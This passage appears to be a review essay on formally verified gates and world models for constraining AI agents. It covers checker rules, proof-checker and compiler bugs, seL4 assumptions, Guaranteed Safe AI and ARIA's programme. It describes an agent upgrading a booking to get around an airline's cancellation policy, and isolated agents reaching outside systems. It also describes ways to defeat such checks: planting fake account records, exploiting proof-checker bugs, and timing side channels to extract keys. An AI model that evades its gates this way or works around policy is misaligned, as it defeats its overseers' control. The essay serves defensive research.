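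A more specific rule, which flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's earlier records, did better. In the banking tasks, it raised false alarms in 24% of harmless runs, compared with 44% for a rule that flagged every unapproved payment, though detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

But an attacker can write into those records. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged run, formatted like an account entry and naming the attacker as a past recipient. The rule then accepted the payment in 94% of the flagged banking runs. A similar trick got past a rule about email recipients in 99% of cases. This attack targets only the checker and does not involve the language model.

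The repaired rules trust a name only if it was returned by a lookup the agent made. After this change, none of the planted lines worked, and the rules caught just as many of the original attacks with no extra false alarms. An attacker who controls the database behind the lookup could still succeed. The repaired and unrepaired rules gave identical results on runs without planted lines, so distinguishing sound rules from unsound ones requires testing against an attacker who targets the checker. Because this test was a replay, it measured only detection. Of the successful AgentDojo attacks, 29.9% triggered none of the five general rules.

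### Gates that made no clear difference

Missing information can also make a gate block the wrong requests. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents through 2,160 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, with and without three gates. One gate checked the evidence before the agent changed any data, one returned rejected changes to the agent for correction, and one stopped the conversation and passed it to a human. Without gates, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, and the gates did not reduce this rate by a statistically significant amount.

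Im attributed some of the failures to the evidence summary given to the gates. It left out facts such as an order's status and whether the customer had logged in, so the gates rejected valid requests. This explanation is probable but not established. FORGE improved results on the same benchmark, so Im's finding shows that adding a gate doesn't guarantee better results, not that gates in general fail there.

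The study also casts doubt on the practice, common among companies, of having a language model read each conversation and judge whether it went well. Human annotators confirmed that the agent made a forbidden change in 11 conversations. The main judge model passed at least 10 of these, even when given the policy, and a stronger judge passed six. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred, but it needs an answer key, which a live service doesn't have.

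Comparing the final state of the database with an answer key can miss violations too. In one run that He and colleagues examined, an agent without a checker upgraded a booking to business class, apparently to make it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. They regard this as a workaround that the airline's policy doesn't permit. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the booking was supposed to end up cancelled. The cancellation rule they wrote for Soteria accepts any business-class booking, so it would also allow this cancellation.

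## What a proof assumes about the machine it runs on

A gate offers no protection once an attacker controls it. An attacker who gets their own code to run inside the refund gate, for example, can order any payment, whatever rule the original code obeyed. Engineers usually defend against such attacks one kind at a time. In *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, the MIT computer scientist Adam Chlipala (2018) describes the usual picture, in which each attack needs its own antibodies, which defenders get only by surviving a similar attack.

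### Ruling out attacks that nobody listed

Chlipala's *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* (2026) argues from three premises that a proof of almost any specification also rules out code injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run new code.

1. The specification forbids at least one behaviour that the programming language can express.
2. An attacker who could inject arbitrary code could make the program behave in that way.
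3. The proof shows that the program never behaves in that way, on any input.

It follows that no input lets an attacker inject arbitrary code.

Chlipala's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Suppose the service has been proved to meet a specification whose only requirement is that every output be positive. If some request could overrun a memory buffer and make the service run code hidden in the request, an attacker could send code that returns 0. The proof shows that no request produces 0, so no such request exists.

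This reasoning does not depend on buffers, so it applies equally to database injections and to attacks that stitch together fragments of a program's own code. The developers of seL4 similarly say that their kernel's proof of functional correctness implies "for free" that the kernel has no buffer overflows.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise can fail if something stands between the injected code and the output. Suppose the service gets its sums from an unverified component, and a verified last step replaces any answer below 1 with 1. An engineer can then prove that every output is positive. An attacker who takes over the component can still run any code there and make the service return wrong sums, though none below 1.

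An agent behind a gate is in the same position as that component. Chlipala considers a shopping agent with a bug that makes it repeat its last order forever, and argues that even a specification that only forbids exceeding the card's limit would rule out the bug, because the repeated order might be huge. But if a gate enforces the limit, the agent can repeat its order until the gate refuses, and the system as a whole still meets the specification, so the proof protects only the gate from subversion.

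The third premise has a different weakness. A proof describes a program in a mathematical model, which may contain lists and numbers but no memory addresses. Buffers can't overflow in such a model, so the proof doesn't show that they can't overflow on a real computer. Whatever lies below the level the model describes belongs to the trusted base, which is everything a proof doesn't cover but that must work correctly for the proof to hold in practice.

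### The checker and the compiler

The trusted base for Moon and Varshney's gate includes the Dafny verifier, the compiler that turns the verified source into Python, the software that runs Python, the operating system and the hardware. Faults in the verifier are the most alarming in principle because they could make any proof worthless, but they have been rare. In *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025), Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, lists an invalid proof, a proved property that isn't the one people need, and a false assumption. Wayne mentions bugs in the prover only for completeness, because the other problems are much more common.

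That is a fair judgement about accidents, but AI has made it easier to search for such bugs deliberately. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs within a week, each of which let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), that bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs.

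The other bug did get past comparator. Ramana Kumar had used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report, according to a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An independently written checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug. But according to Lean's release notes, Kumar showed how one proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, so a second checker isn't a complete defence.

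How dangerous a checker bug is depends on who writes the proofs. If engineers prove a gate correct before deployment, a bug matters only if their proof exploits it by accident, or if they had an AI write the proof and it exploited the bug on purpose. In the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, the agent supplies a new proof with every call, so an agent that knew of a suitable bug might be able to "prove" that any call was safe.

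Compilers cause trouble in another way, because a proof is about the program's logical definition, but the computer runs the compiled version. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits found a disagreement between the two in a Lean function that extracts part of a string (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). For a one-byte extract at an extremely large position, the logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code returned the entire original string.

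Lean allows proofs to use the results of compiled code if the author chooses to trust the compiler. Trail of Bits used this option to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, then used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. A careful reader could have spotted the trick, because Lean lists the compiler among the assumptions of such a theorem. But anyone who runs a compiled program trusts the compiler, so a gate that used the faulty string function to inspect a file path could have had a flawless proof and still examined the wrong text.

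### What testers found around verified code

The compression program that de Moura described, lean-zip, has since had a more demanding test. Its main theorem is that, for every input d smaller than one gigabyte,

decompress(compress(d)) = d.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip. The experimenter first removed all the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. In 105,823,818 executions, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is partly due to Lean's type system, which excludes many memory errors even from programs that nobody has proved correct.

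The agent did find a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. On a 64-bit computer, this sum wraps around to zero when it reaches 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime therefore reserves only 23 bytes, then tries to read up to n bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file triggers the overflow if the size of its compressed data is falsely recorded as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes.

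Chlipala's argument should exclude this kind of error. The theorem about lean-zip is still true, because in its model a request for an array always produces an array of the right size. Attackers can often use such overflows to run their own code, although the experiment did not demonstrate this.

The agent's other discovery was a denial-of-service vulnerability. The part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives used the size listed in the file without checking it, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part. The main theorem doesn't rule out the crash either, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can send other data.

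Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues had earlier found much the same pattern in verified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) reports 16 bugs across three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep copies of data consistent across several servers.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A client could hide a second command inside the first |
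| Specification | 2 | A server that carried out duplicated requests twice would still pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool could report that any program was correct |

The team spent more than eight months looking for bugs, and none of those they found was in the verified protocols. In a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs, they counted 12 bugs in the corresponding code. They caution against comparing the totals directly, because those systems are much larger and have many more users.

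The hidden command is an injection attack on a verified system. Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but it didn't check for line breaks inside a client's arguments. If an argument contained one, the server read the rest of the argument as a new command. The proof covered what the server did with commands after reading them. A gate likewise depends on the parser that turns an agent's text into typed actions.

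The build tool stopped reading at Dafny's message that there were no errors, so it missed the next message, which reported that the prover had crashed. The distributed version of IronFleet included a prover that crashed on startup because it came with incompatible libraries.

Most of these bugs were in a few hundred lines of code where verified and unverified parts meet, so they are easier to find than one might expect from the size of the trusted base. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for this code that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

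### The kernel, the hardware and timing

Below the language runtime is the operating system. The seL4 kernel probably has the most thorough proof of any, and its developers publish a list of what that proof leaves out. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the main items are:

- about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors), which mostly handle entry to the kernel and exit from it;
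- about 1,200 lines that start the kernel;
- the management of the processor's caches, which keep copies of recently used data;
- devices that write to memory directly, without going through the processor, and could overwrite the kernel;
- the hardware, which has to behave as the model predicts.

The developers also had to work out by hand which conditions keep the kernel's own access to memory safe, and their proof would not reveal a condition they had missed. They advise anyone who doubts the proof to question these assumptions rather than the prover. Even so, the list of assumptions is short. Most agents run on much larger operating systems that have no such proof.

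Timing is a more awkward problem, because a program can leak secrets while doing exactly what its specification requires. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison (2026) illustrates this with two programs that share a processor's cache. When the first program uses a certain part of memory, its data displaces some of the second program's data from the cache. The second program then takes longer to read that data, and can infer from the delay which part of memory the first program used. The kernel's memory protection has still worked, because neither program has read the other's memory.

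The seL4 proof of confidentiality does not cover leaks through timing, and Chlipala concedes that a specification may overlook leaks of this kind. The gate holds passwords and keys that the agent must not see. If the two share a processor, the agent may be able to work out a key from timing and then make payments without the gate. Because of side channels like this one, *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* recommends treating verification as one layer of defence among several.

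### The assumption most exposed to the agent

Effect exclusivity is harder to establish than the correctness of a compiler, because it is a claim about every possible route from the agent to the outside world, including files, network connections, shared memory and messages to other programs. The developers have to close all of these routes, because the agent could use any one they missed.

An agent may not even need to attack anything to act outside the proof's guarantees. Moon and Varshney warn that their theorem does not cover direct calls from Python to the file system or the network. A developer could accidentally allow such calls, for instance by adding a step that opens whatever file the agent names without going through a typed action.

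Deliberate isolation can fail too. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents reached outside systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026).

Ciliberto and colleagues explain why it rarely works to drop the assumption and include the agent's direct actions in the model. Suppose the agent can send emails without the Airlock. It could then send a forbidden email while any tool is running, so the model of every tool has to include that possibility. No call can be proved safe under such a model, so the Airlock has to refuse them all. The alternative is to model what one particular agent would do, but then the guarantee depends on the agent's behaviour again.

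Some direct access is harmless. For instance, an agent can look up public prices by itself if nothing it could do through that connection would break the contract. The models must cover everything the connection allows, without relying on the agent to use it responsibly.

Isolation must also hold while a tool is running. If the agent could change the amount of a payment after the Airlock had checked the proof, a proof about a 90-euro payment could authorise a payment of 900 euros. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore require each tool to receive its input once, at the start of the call. They also require that nothing in the agent's computation affect how the tool runs, which is difficult to ensure on a shared processor. An agent that kept the processor busy might delay the control step meant to stop a cloud job before its bill reaches the limit.

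### Verifying or isolating the remaining layers

Advocates of verification can reply that engineers can prove these layers correct as well, and some already have. The original paper on the kernel, *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*, assumed a correct compiler. On several kinds of processor, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so users there no longer have to trust the compiler. seL4's developers think they could in theory remove every item on their list, though combining the necessary proofs in one framework remains a serious scientific challenge. Some assumptions about the physical world would always remain, because a cosmic ray can change a value in memory even on a fully verified system.

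Verification has gone further for smaller systems. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Chlipala and colleagues, 2024) proves the correctness of a server that runs without an operating system, and the proof covers the final machine code. *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) extends verification from the application down to the circuit and also rules out timing leaks.

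Formal verification is difficult to scale. The seL4 team needed about 19 lines of proof for each line of C, and at that rate a million lines of code would need about 19 million lines of proof. AI agents can now write proofs nearly that long, as they did for Fermat's Last Theorem, but that theorem can be stated in one line. Somebody would first have to specify everything a million lines of ordinary software should do, and then update the proofs whenever the software changed.

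Isolation requires less proof work because only the barrier needs a proof, not the software on the other side of it. In *Modular Verification for Computer Security*, Appel argues that a protection mechanism needs a proof of full functional correctness, not just of safety.

For an agent, the barrier could be a separate computer that runs only the gate and connects to the agent's machine by a single cable. The gate and the agent would no longer share a cache, and an agent that found a flaw in its own operating system would gain control of only its own machine. The owner would have to pay for the extra computer, accept slower tool calls and route every tool through the gate. The arrangement would still fail if someone forgot to remove a second network connection from the agent's machine.

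## From permitted actions to safe outcomes: the need for a model of the world

A gate controls only which requests go through, so a request it permits can still cause harm, even if the gate runs on its own computer exactly as its proof describes. Suppose a water company's gate lets an agent set the inlet valve of a storage tank anywhere from shut to fully open, because each setting is right at some time of day. If the agent leaves the valve open when the tank is nearly full, it floods the pumping station. A hospital's purchasing agent can stay within its budget and still buy up a drug that another hospital urgently needs. A permitted message can send an engineer to repair a machine that is still running.

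The rules in earlier sections are mostly about what the gate receives and emits. To prove anything about floods or shortages, engineers also need a world model, a mathematical description of how actions change the surroundings.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the best-known plan of this kind. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
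- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in the terms of that model;
- a verifier, which produces a guarantee, open to audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the model.

"Safety" here covers any important requirement, not only safety properties in the strict sense. The AI can remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only if they pass verification.

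The guarantee may be a proof that no violation can happen in the model. More often it would be an upper bound on a probability:

P(the system violates the specification, given the world model) ≤ δ.

The phrase "given the world model" matters a great deal, as a calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues shows. Suppose the system provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then

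P(the system meets the specification in reality) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a controller acts once a second and its model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each time, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99.6% over an hour, 91.7% over a day and about 7% over a month. The real record would probably be better, since a wrong prediction doesn't always cause harm. But the guarantee still weakens over time, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. They also want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simple backup controller that takes over when the two differ.

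The calculation needs a value for ε, which the model can't supply. An agent may also make ε larger by searching thousands of plans for the one with the best predicted result, because such a search tends to pick plans whose results the model overestimates.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked, regardless of how hard it would be to build.

| Component | Lowest level | Middle levels | Highest levels |
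|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | A black-box simulator (1); a learned causal model, tested against human-made ones (2); a causal model that experts have fully audited (3) | A model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical laws (4); no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds (5) |
| Specification (0–7) | None | Human judges (1); ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets (2); handwritten rules for limited properties (3); logic with neural networks for some concepts (4); AI-written parts that people have audited (5) | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties (6); everything people might want, in all contexts (7) |
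| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Tests (1–3); fuzzing (4–5); methods that would cover every input if they ran forever (6–7) | A known limit on what a finite run has missed (8); a sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero (9); the same with a proof that people can read (10) |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The refund gate has a level 9 verifier and a level 3 specification. It hardly needs a world model because its rule concerns its own records. But a high level in one component can't make up for a low level in another, so a level 9 proof based on a black-box simulator establishes only what happens in the simulator.

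Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this effort is justified because testing isn't enough. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Their comparison is with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

### A tank that no agent can overfill

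For some machines, engineers can write a good enough model in a few lines. The tank is one of them. Let h be the depth of the water in metres and q the inflow, measured in metres of depth per minute. The tank overflows if h exceeds 10. Suppose the model makes these assumptions:

- only the valve adds water;
- the town draws water off at some unknown rate d, which is never negative;
- the valve closes gradually, so q can fall by 0.1 in each minute.

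A gate that waited until h reached 10 would act too late. Closing the valve from a flow of q takes 10q minutes, and the average flow during that time is q/2, so up to 5q² more metres of water come in. The gate therefore calculates

B = h + 5q² − 10.

B is how far above the rim the water would end up if the valve started closing now and nobody used any water. The gate lets the agent set the valve freely while B is negative, but overrides the agent and closes the valve at full speed whenever B is zero or more.

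Suppose B starts at or below zero. While the valve is closing, h changes at the rate q − d and 5q² changes at the rate 10q × (−0.1), so B changes at the rate

(q − d) − q = −d ≤ 0.

Once the valve is shut, q is 0 and B still changes at the rate −d. To exceed zero, B would have to reach zero and then rise. But the gate keeps the valve closing whenever B is at or above zero, and B can't rise while the valve is closing or shut, so B never exceeds zero. The tank overflows only if h exceeds 10, which would make B positive, so it never overflows, whatever the agent requests.

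B is a barrier function, which means that its value depends on the state, starts at or below zero, can't rise above zero and is positive in every unsafe state. It lets engineers check an invariant for quantities that change continuously. For example, B is zero when the depth is 9.2 metres and the flow is 0.4. The gate starts closing the valve, and the flow stops four minutes later with the water no higher than the rim. The same reasoning works for a car approaching an obstacle, with the braking distance in place of 5q².

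As with proofs, finding a barrier function is usually much harder than checking one. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes training neural networks to find certificates of this kind for systems too complicated to analyse by hand, such as a power grid with a neural controller.

The model of the tank allows every possible pattern of water use instead of predicting what people will do, and the proof covers all of these patterns. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach, called nondeterminism, for modelling human behaviour generally. They doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable, and point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with human-level ability across all tasks.

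The proof doesn't guarantee safety if its assumptions are false. If rust makes the valve close at half speed, closing it from a flow of 0.4 lets in up to 1.6 metres of water instead of 0.8, and the level could reach 10.8 metres. Heavy rain into an open tank would break another assumption. A real gate would also need a margin for sensor errors and for the time between its checks. Engineers can measure all of these, and none depends on how clever the agent is, provided it can't tamper with the equipment.

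### How far physics and engineering models can be trusted

Most of the dangers people fear from AI are less like a tank. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann identifies one critique by Andrew Dickson and one by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) expects no strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best, there may be guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods. One of Dickson's examples is the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but nobody proved that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Similarly, despite the money spent on self-driving cars, none comes with a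 proof that it won't crash.

Omohundro, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, answers with the example of modern bridges. Engineers have equations for them, tables of material properties and a good idea of when these apply. Many bridges have stood for centuries. A proof checker could confirm that an AI's bridge design follows the same rules. Omohundro adds that physicists already have a complete theory of the forces that matter in everyday conditions, so the foundations for such models exist.

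Bridges show that a model can support justified confidence for a long time, which counts against Dickson's broad claim. But the rules of bridge design assume an engineer who wants the bridge to stand. An AI that wanted it to fall could search for a design that follows every rule and still fails. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, his 2024 post with Ben Goldhaber, Omohundro acknowledges that if an adversary can interfere with the manufacture of steel beams, the engineers' model of the beams no longer holds. A formal model would therefore need to include that possibility too. A complete theory of particles doesn't solve this, because nobody can calculate a bridge's behavior from its particles.

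*Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (Omohundro, 2024) invited questions, and Jobst Heitzig raised the problem of the model gap. Every model is somewhat wrong, he pointed out, so it is unclear what a guarantee based on one establishes. For the tank, a reasonable answer is that an overflow can happen only if one of a few listed faults occurs. This is useful to an engineer who can inspect the valve.

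Dickson also says that advocates want a failure rate of exactly zero. This description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they describe proof as the only path that guarantees controlled AGI, while Dalrymple and colleagues accept a bound above zero. Dickson replies that an estimate, such as a 1% chance that a DNA machine makes a dangerous pathogen, is much less interesting than a guarantee. He is right about 1%, but a sound bound of one in a billion would be very valuable if anyone could establish it.

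### The DNA machine

The sharpest disagreement is about biology. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-checking DNA synthesiser would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of human DNA does, and the proof would also have to cover quantum chemistry.

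Dickson reaches a similar conclusion by considering the simulation such a proof might need. Predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

Omohundro replies that nobody has to make this prediction. The machine could be restricted to DNA sequences that an authority has reviewed and digitally signed. The proof would then show only that the machine can't make unsigned sequences, which is a claim about cryptography and hardware.

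The two sides are partly discussing different proposals, and Dalrymple and colleagues make both. They list synthesisers that provably can't produce certain pathogens among the easy early projects. But they also describe an AI that checks, for any sequence, whether the risk of harmful uses is below a set bound. The critics are right that this second proposal is far beyond current science. Omohundro's version is feasible because it needs no world model. It allows only the actions on a list, and a committee has to judge what belongs on that list.

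That judgement can be hard even for experts. A commenter on *Provably Safe AI* suggests the exercise of writing a world model and a specification for a biology lab that block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of biologist Kevin Esvelt.

Dickson also objects that a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine they have is the one the proof describes. This objection applies to signed sequences and to every other proof about a physical device. Omohundro's answer is hardware that erases its cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with it.

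### Bounds instead of simulations

A simulation also needs data about the initial state of what it simulates. Dickson cites a Google project that took years to map about one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Nobody will soon have the data for a safety proof that depends on simulating people.

According to Omohundro, a proof usually needs only a bound on what a system can do. Take a weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k. Its total energy E stays constant, where v is its speed, x its distance from the resting point and

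E = ½mv² + ½kx².

The first term is never negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). If we know E, we can establish this limit without calculating the motion or knowing where the weight started. The proof about the tank avoids simulation in the same way.

However, bounds can be correct but too wide to be useful. Omohundro gives an example from interval arithmetic, which tracks the range in which each number must lie. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but the method treats the two x's as independent and concludes only that the result is between −1 and 1. Another commenter points out that in a large language model, such errors grow until the final range excludes nothing.

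Better methods give tighter bounds, and Omohundro doesn't insist on bounding the language model. The AI could instead write a simple control program and prove it safe. That would work for the tank but wouldn't help with a virus, because the difficult part is the body, not the program. The spring and the tank are easy because someone found a simple quantity that limits everything else, and nobody has found one that limits what a new virus does to a person.

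AI may help to find such quantities and build models. Dickson accepts that AI will get better at proving theorems but expects it to help little with modelling until superintelligence arrives, which would be too late. On Dickson's definition, an AGI would only add more expert-level workers to fields where experts have already worked for millions of hours. In August 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to match people with PhDs at theorem proving in about two years.

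That forecast has held up well, as the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. Dickson didn't dispute the forecast, so its success does little to resolve the disagreement between the two sides. But the proof was completed quickly, which suggests that Dickson underrates how much extra expert labour can achieve. Progress may still be slower in biology than in mathematics, because much of the missing knowledge has to come from experiments, and adding more agents doesn't make cells grow faster.

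### People as part of the world

A message is an even harder case than a virus. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a world model must cover human society as well as physics, because many of the unforeseen effects of AI will be social. Theories in physics have fairly clear limits. Newton's laws of motion, for instance, work at speeds far below that of light. Theories of history, psychology and economics rarely have such clear limits, and most aren't meant to predict what people will do.

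The tank model could allow for everything people might do because they could only use water, which can't make the tank overflow. But a person who reads a message can do almost anything. If the model allows every reaction, any message might lead to harm, and the verifier has to reject them all. If the model allows fewer reactions, somebody has to justify leaving out the rest.

A commenter on Ammann's response to critics asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology without missing something. Another commenter there calls the idea of sound and useful approximations "risible" but likes the plan to monitor systems as they run. Worden is somewhat more hopeful, suggesting that a model could assign broad probabilities to what people might do. The verifier would then block more actions because their results would be less certain.

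Omohundro proposes to formalise society's rules instead of predicting how its members will behave. Voting systems and prediction markets have exact rules, and a proof can show that software follows them. When a commenter objected that this does nothing about AI-designed bioweapons, Omohundro described it as a first stage that more ambitious protections could build on. It is a sensible first stage, but proving that a system counts votes correctly does not protect against an AI that deceives the voters.

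A better approach, where possible, is to design a system so that its safety doesn't depend on most of the world. Worden's example is the steam locomotive. Because it runs on rails and hardly ever leaves them, its builders didn't have to consider what it would do on streets, fields or beaches. The drawback is that a locomotive can only go where there are rails, and many companies want AI agents because they can handle almost any task.

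### Verified tools and general AI

Even if biology were easy to model, Hatfield-Dodds would object that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time directly studying what might go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by pointing out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world. A world model makes these assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them, which is an advantage over trusting a company's private tests. But a careful list of threats does this too, and it takes much less work to produce than a formal model.

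They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds because a dangerous AI needs only one plan to succeed and can correct its mistakes along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that no person can audit.

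The other objection concerns proposals to build verified tools with AI instead of building generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software but doubts that it can compete at the tasks machine learning does best. Such a plan would also be unstable, because anyone with a tool that answers questions can turn it into an agent by asking it which action is best, having it reply with commands for a robot, and running this in a loop.

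Omohundro answers that infrastructure should refuse any request from an AI that comes without a proof of safety. The robot would then reject unsafe commands, no matter who wrote the loop. The proposal protects only infrastructure that has such checks. Omohundro concedes that an AI could hide and gather resources elsewhere, and thinks the most dangerous years are those before the checks are widespread. One commenter on *Provably Safe AI* predicts that requiring proofs for every potentially dangerous use would leave AI systems hopelessly uncompetitive.

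There is now little dispute that formal verification is impractical for the network inside a language model. Hatfield-Dodds regards the network's billions of numbers as impossible to verify usefully, and *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, written by a supporter of formal methods, also treats proofs about the network itself as a nonstarter.

A bet about a mechanical lock provides a small test of whether physical proofs are feasible. Goldhaber and Omohundro had proposed designing a lock with a proof that nobody can pick it by mechanical means. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000 that no such design, with at least three working copies, would exist by the end of 2026. The other party later put the chance of meeting the deadline below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. So far, this is better evidence that few people are working on physical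 proofs than that such proofs are impossible. But even for a lock, which is far simpler than a cell, the two sides expected to need an arbitrator to decide whether the proof defined "picking" adequately.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. ARIA committed £59 million to it, according to the online overview *Provable Safe*. Dalrymple directed it at first. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) argued that existing safety techniques bring some benefit but can't ensure safety, even in combination.

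The programme initially aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers", which check an AI's proposed actions against a world model. One strand of the programme would build the mathematical tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results.

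In 2025, ARIA cancelled the main competition for the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. In an interview published that November, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected. A specialised team no longer seemed worth funding, since ordinary models would probably soon have most of the abilities the team was meant to develop. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team.

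Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a new plan in May 2026 that moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning to the tools. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

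This change of direction doesn't show that world models failed. The machine-learning strand ended because AI was progressing quickly, which helps a plan that relies on AI to write proofs. Hopes for gatekeepers fell because of a judgement about what governments will agree to, but a grid operator could still choose to use one without an international agreement. Dalrymple turned to software because results come faster there and AI is making cyberattacks more dangerous. HACMS, an American military research programme, also offered an encouraging precedent. Its verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter.

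The new direction fits the critics' view of which problems are hard. A firewall's surroundings consist largely of other computers and messages in known formats, so modelling them requires little of the physics, biology or psychology that Dickson thinks nobody can model well enough. A verified firewall makes a power station harder for an AI to attack, but it doesn't do a gatekeeper's job of limiting the harm that the station's own AI could do with permitted actions.

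The programme's list still includes physical applications such as electricity grids, medical devices and water treatment, some with a main controller, a monitor and a backup whose combined behaviour carries a certificate. One of these in regular use would be a much better test of Guaranteed Safe AI than a firewall. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and in May 2026 Ammann was still considering whether to invite another round of applications before then.

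## Whether the specification says what people meant

Even a perfect world model wouldn't be enough to make a system safe, because the specification may still leave out something people care about.

### What a proof leaves open

Krentsel and colleagues analyse this problem with six letters. For the refund gate, they stand for the following:

- P, the program, is the gate's code.
- R, the requirements, is the written rule that the recorded total never exceeds 500 dollars.
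- I, the intent, is what the responsible people want, roughly that the agent gives away at most 500 dollars. As soon as someone writes part of it down, that text belongs to R.
- M, the environment model, is the set of conditions that the proof takes into account, such as an agent that can request any integer amount.
- W is the real world, including the service that moves the money.
- E, the evaluator, is whatever accepts or rejects the program, such as a test suite, a reviewer or a proof checker.

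A developer or a coding agent revises P until

E(P, R, M) = pass.

Neither I nor W appears in this formula. But the company needs P to do what I requires in W, and that depends on three separate claims:

1. P meets R in every case that M allows.
2. M includes every condition in W that affects the outcome.
3. Any behaviour that meets R is acceptable under I.

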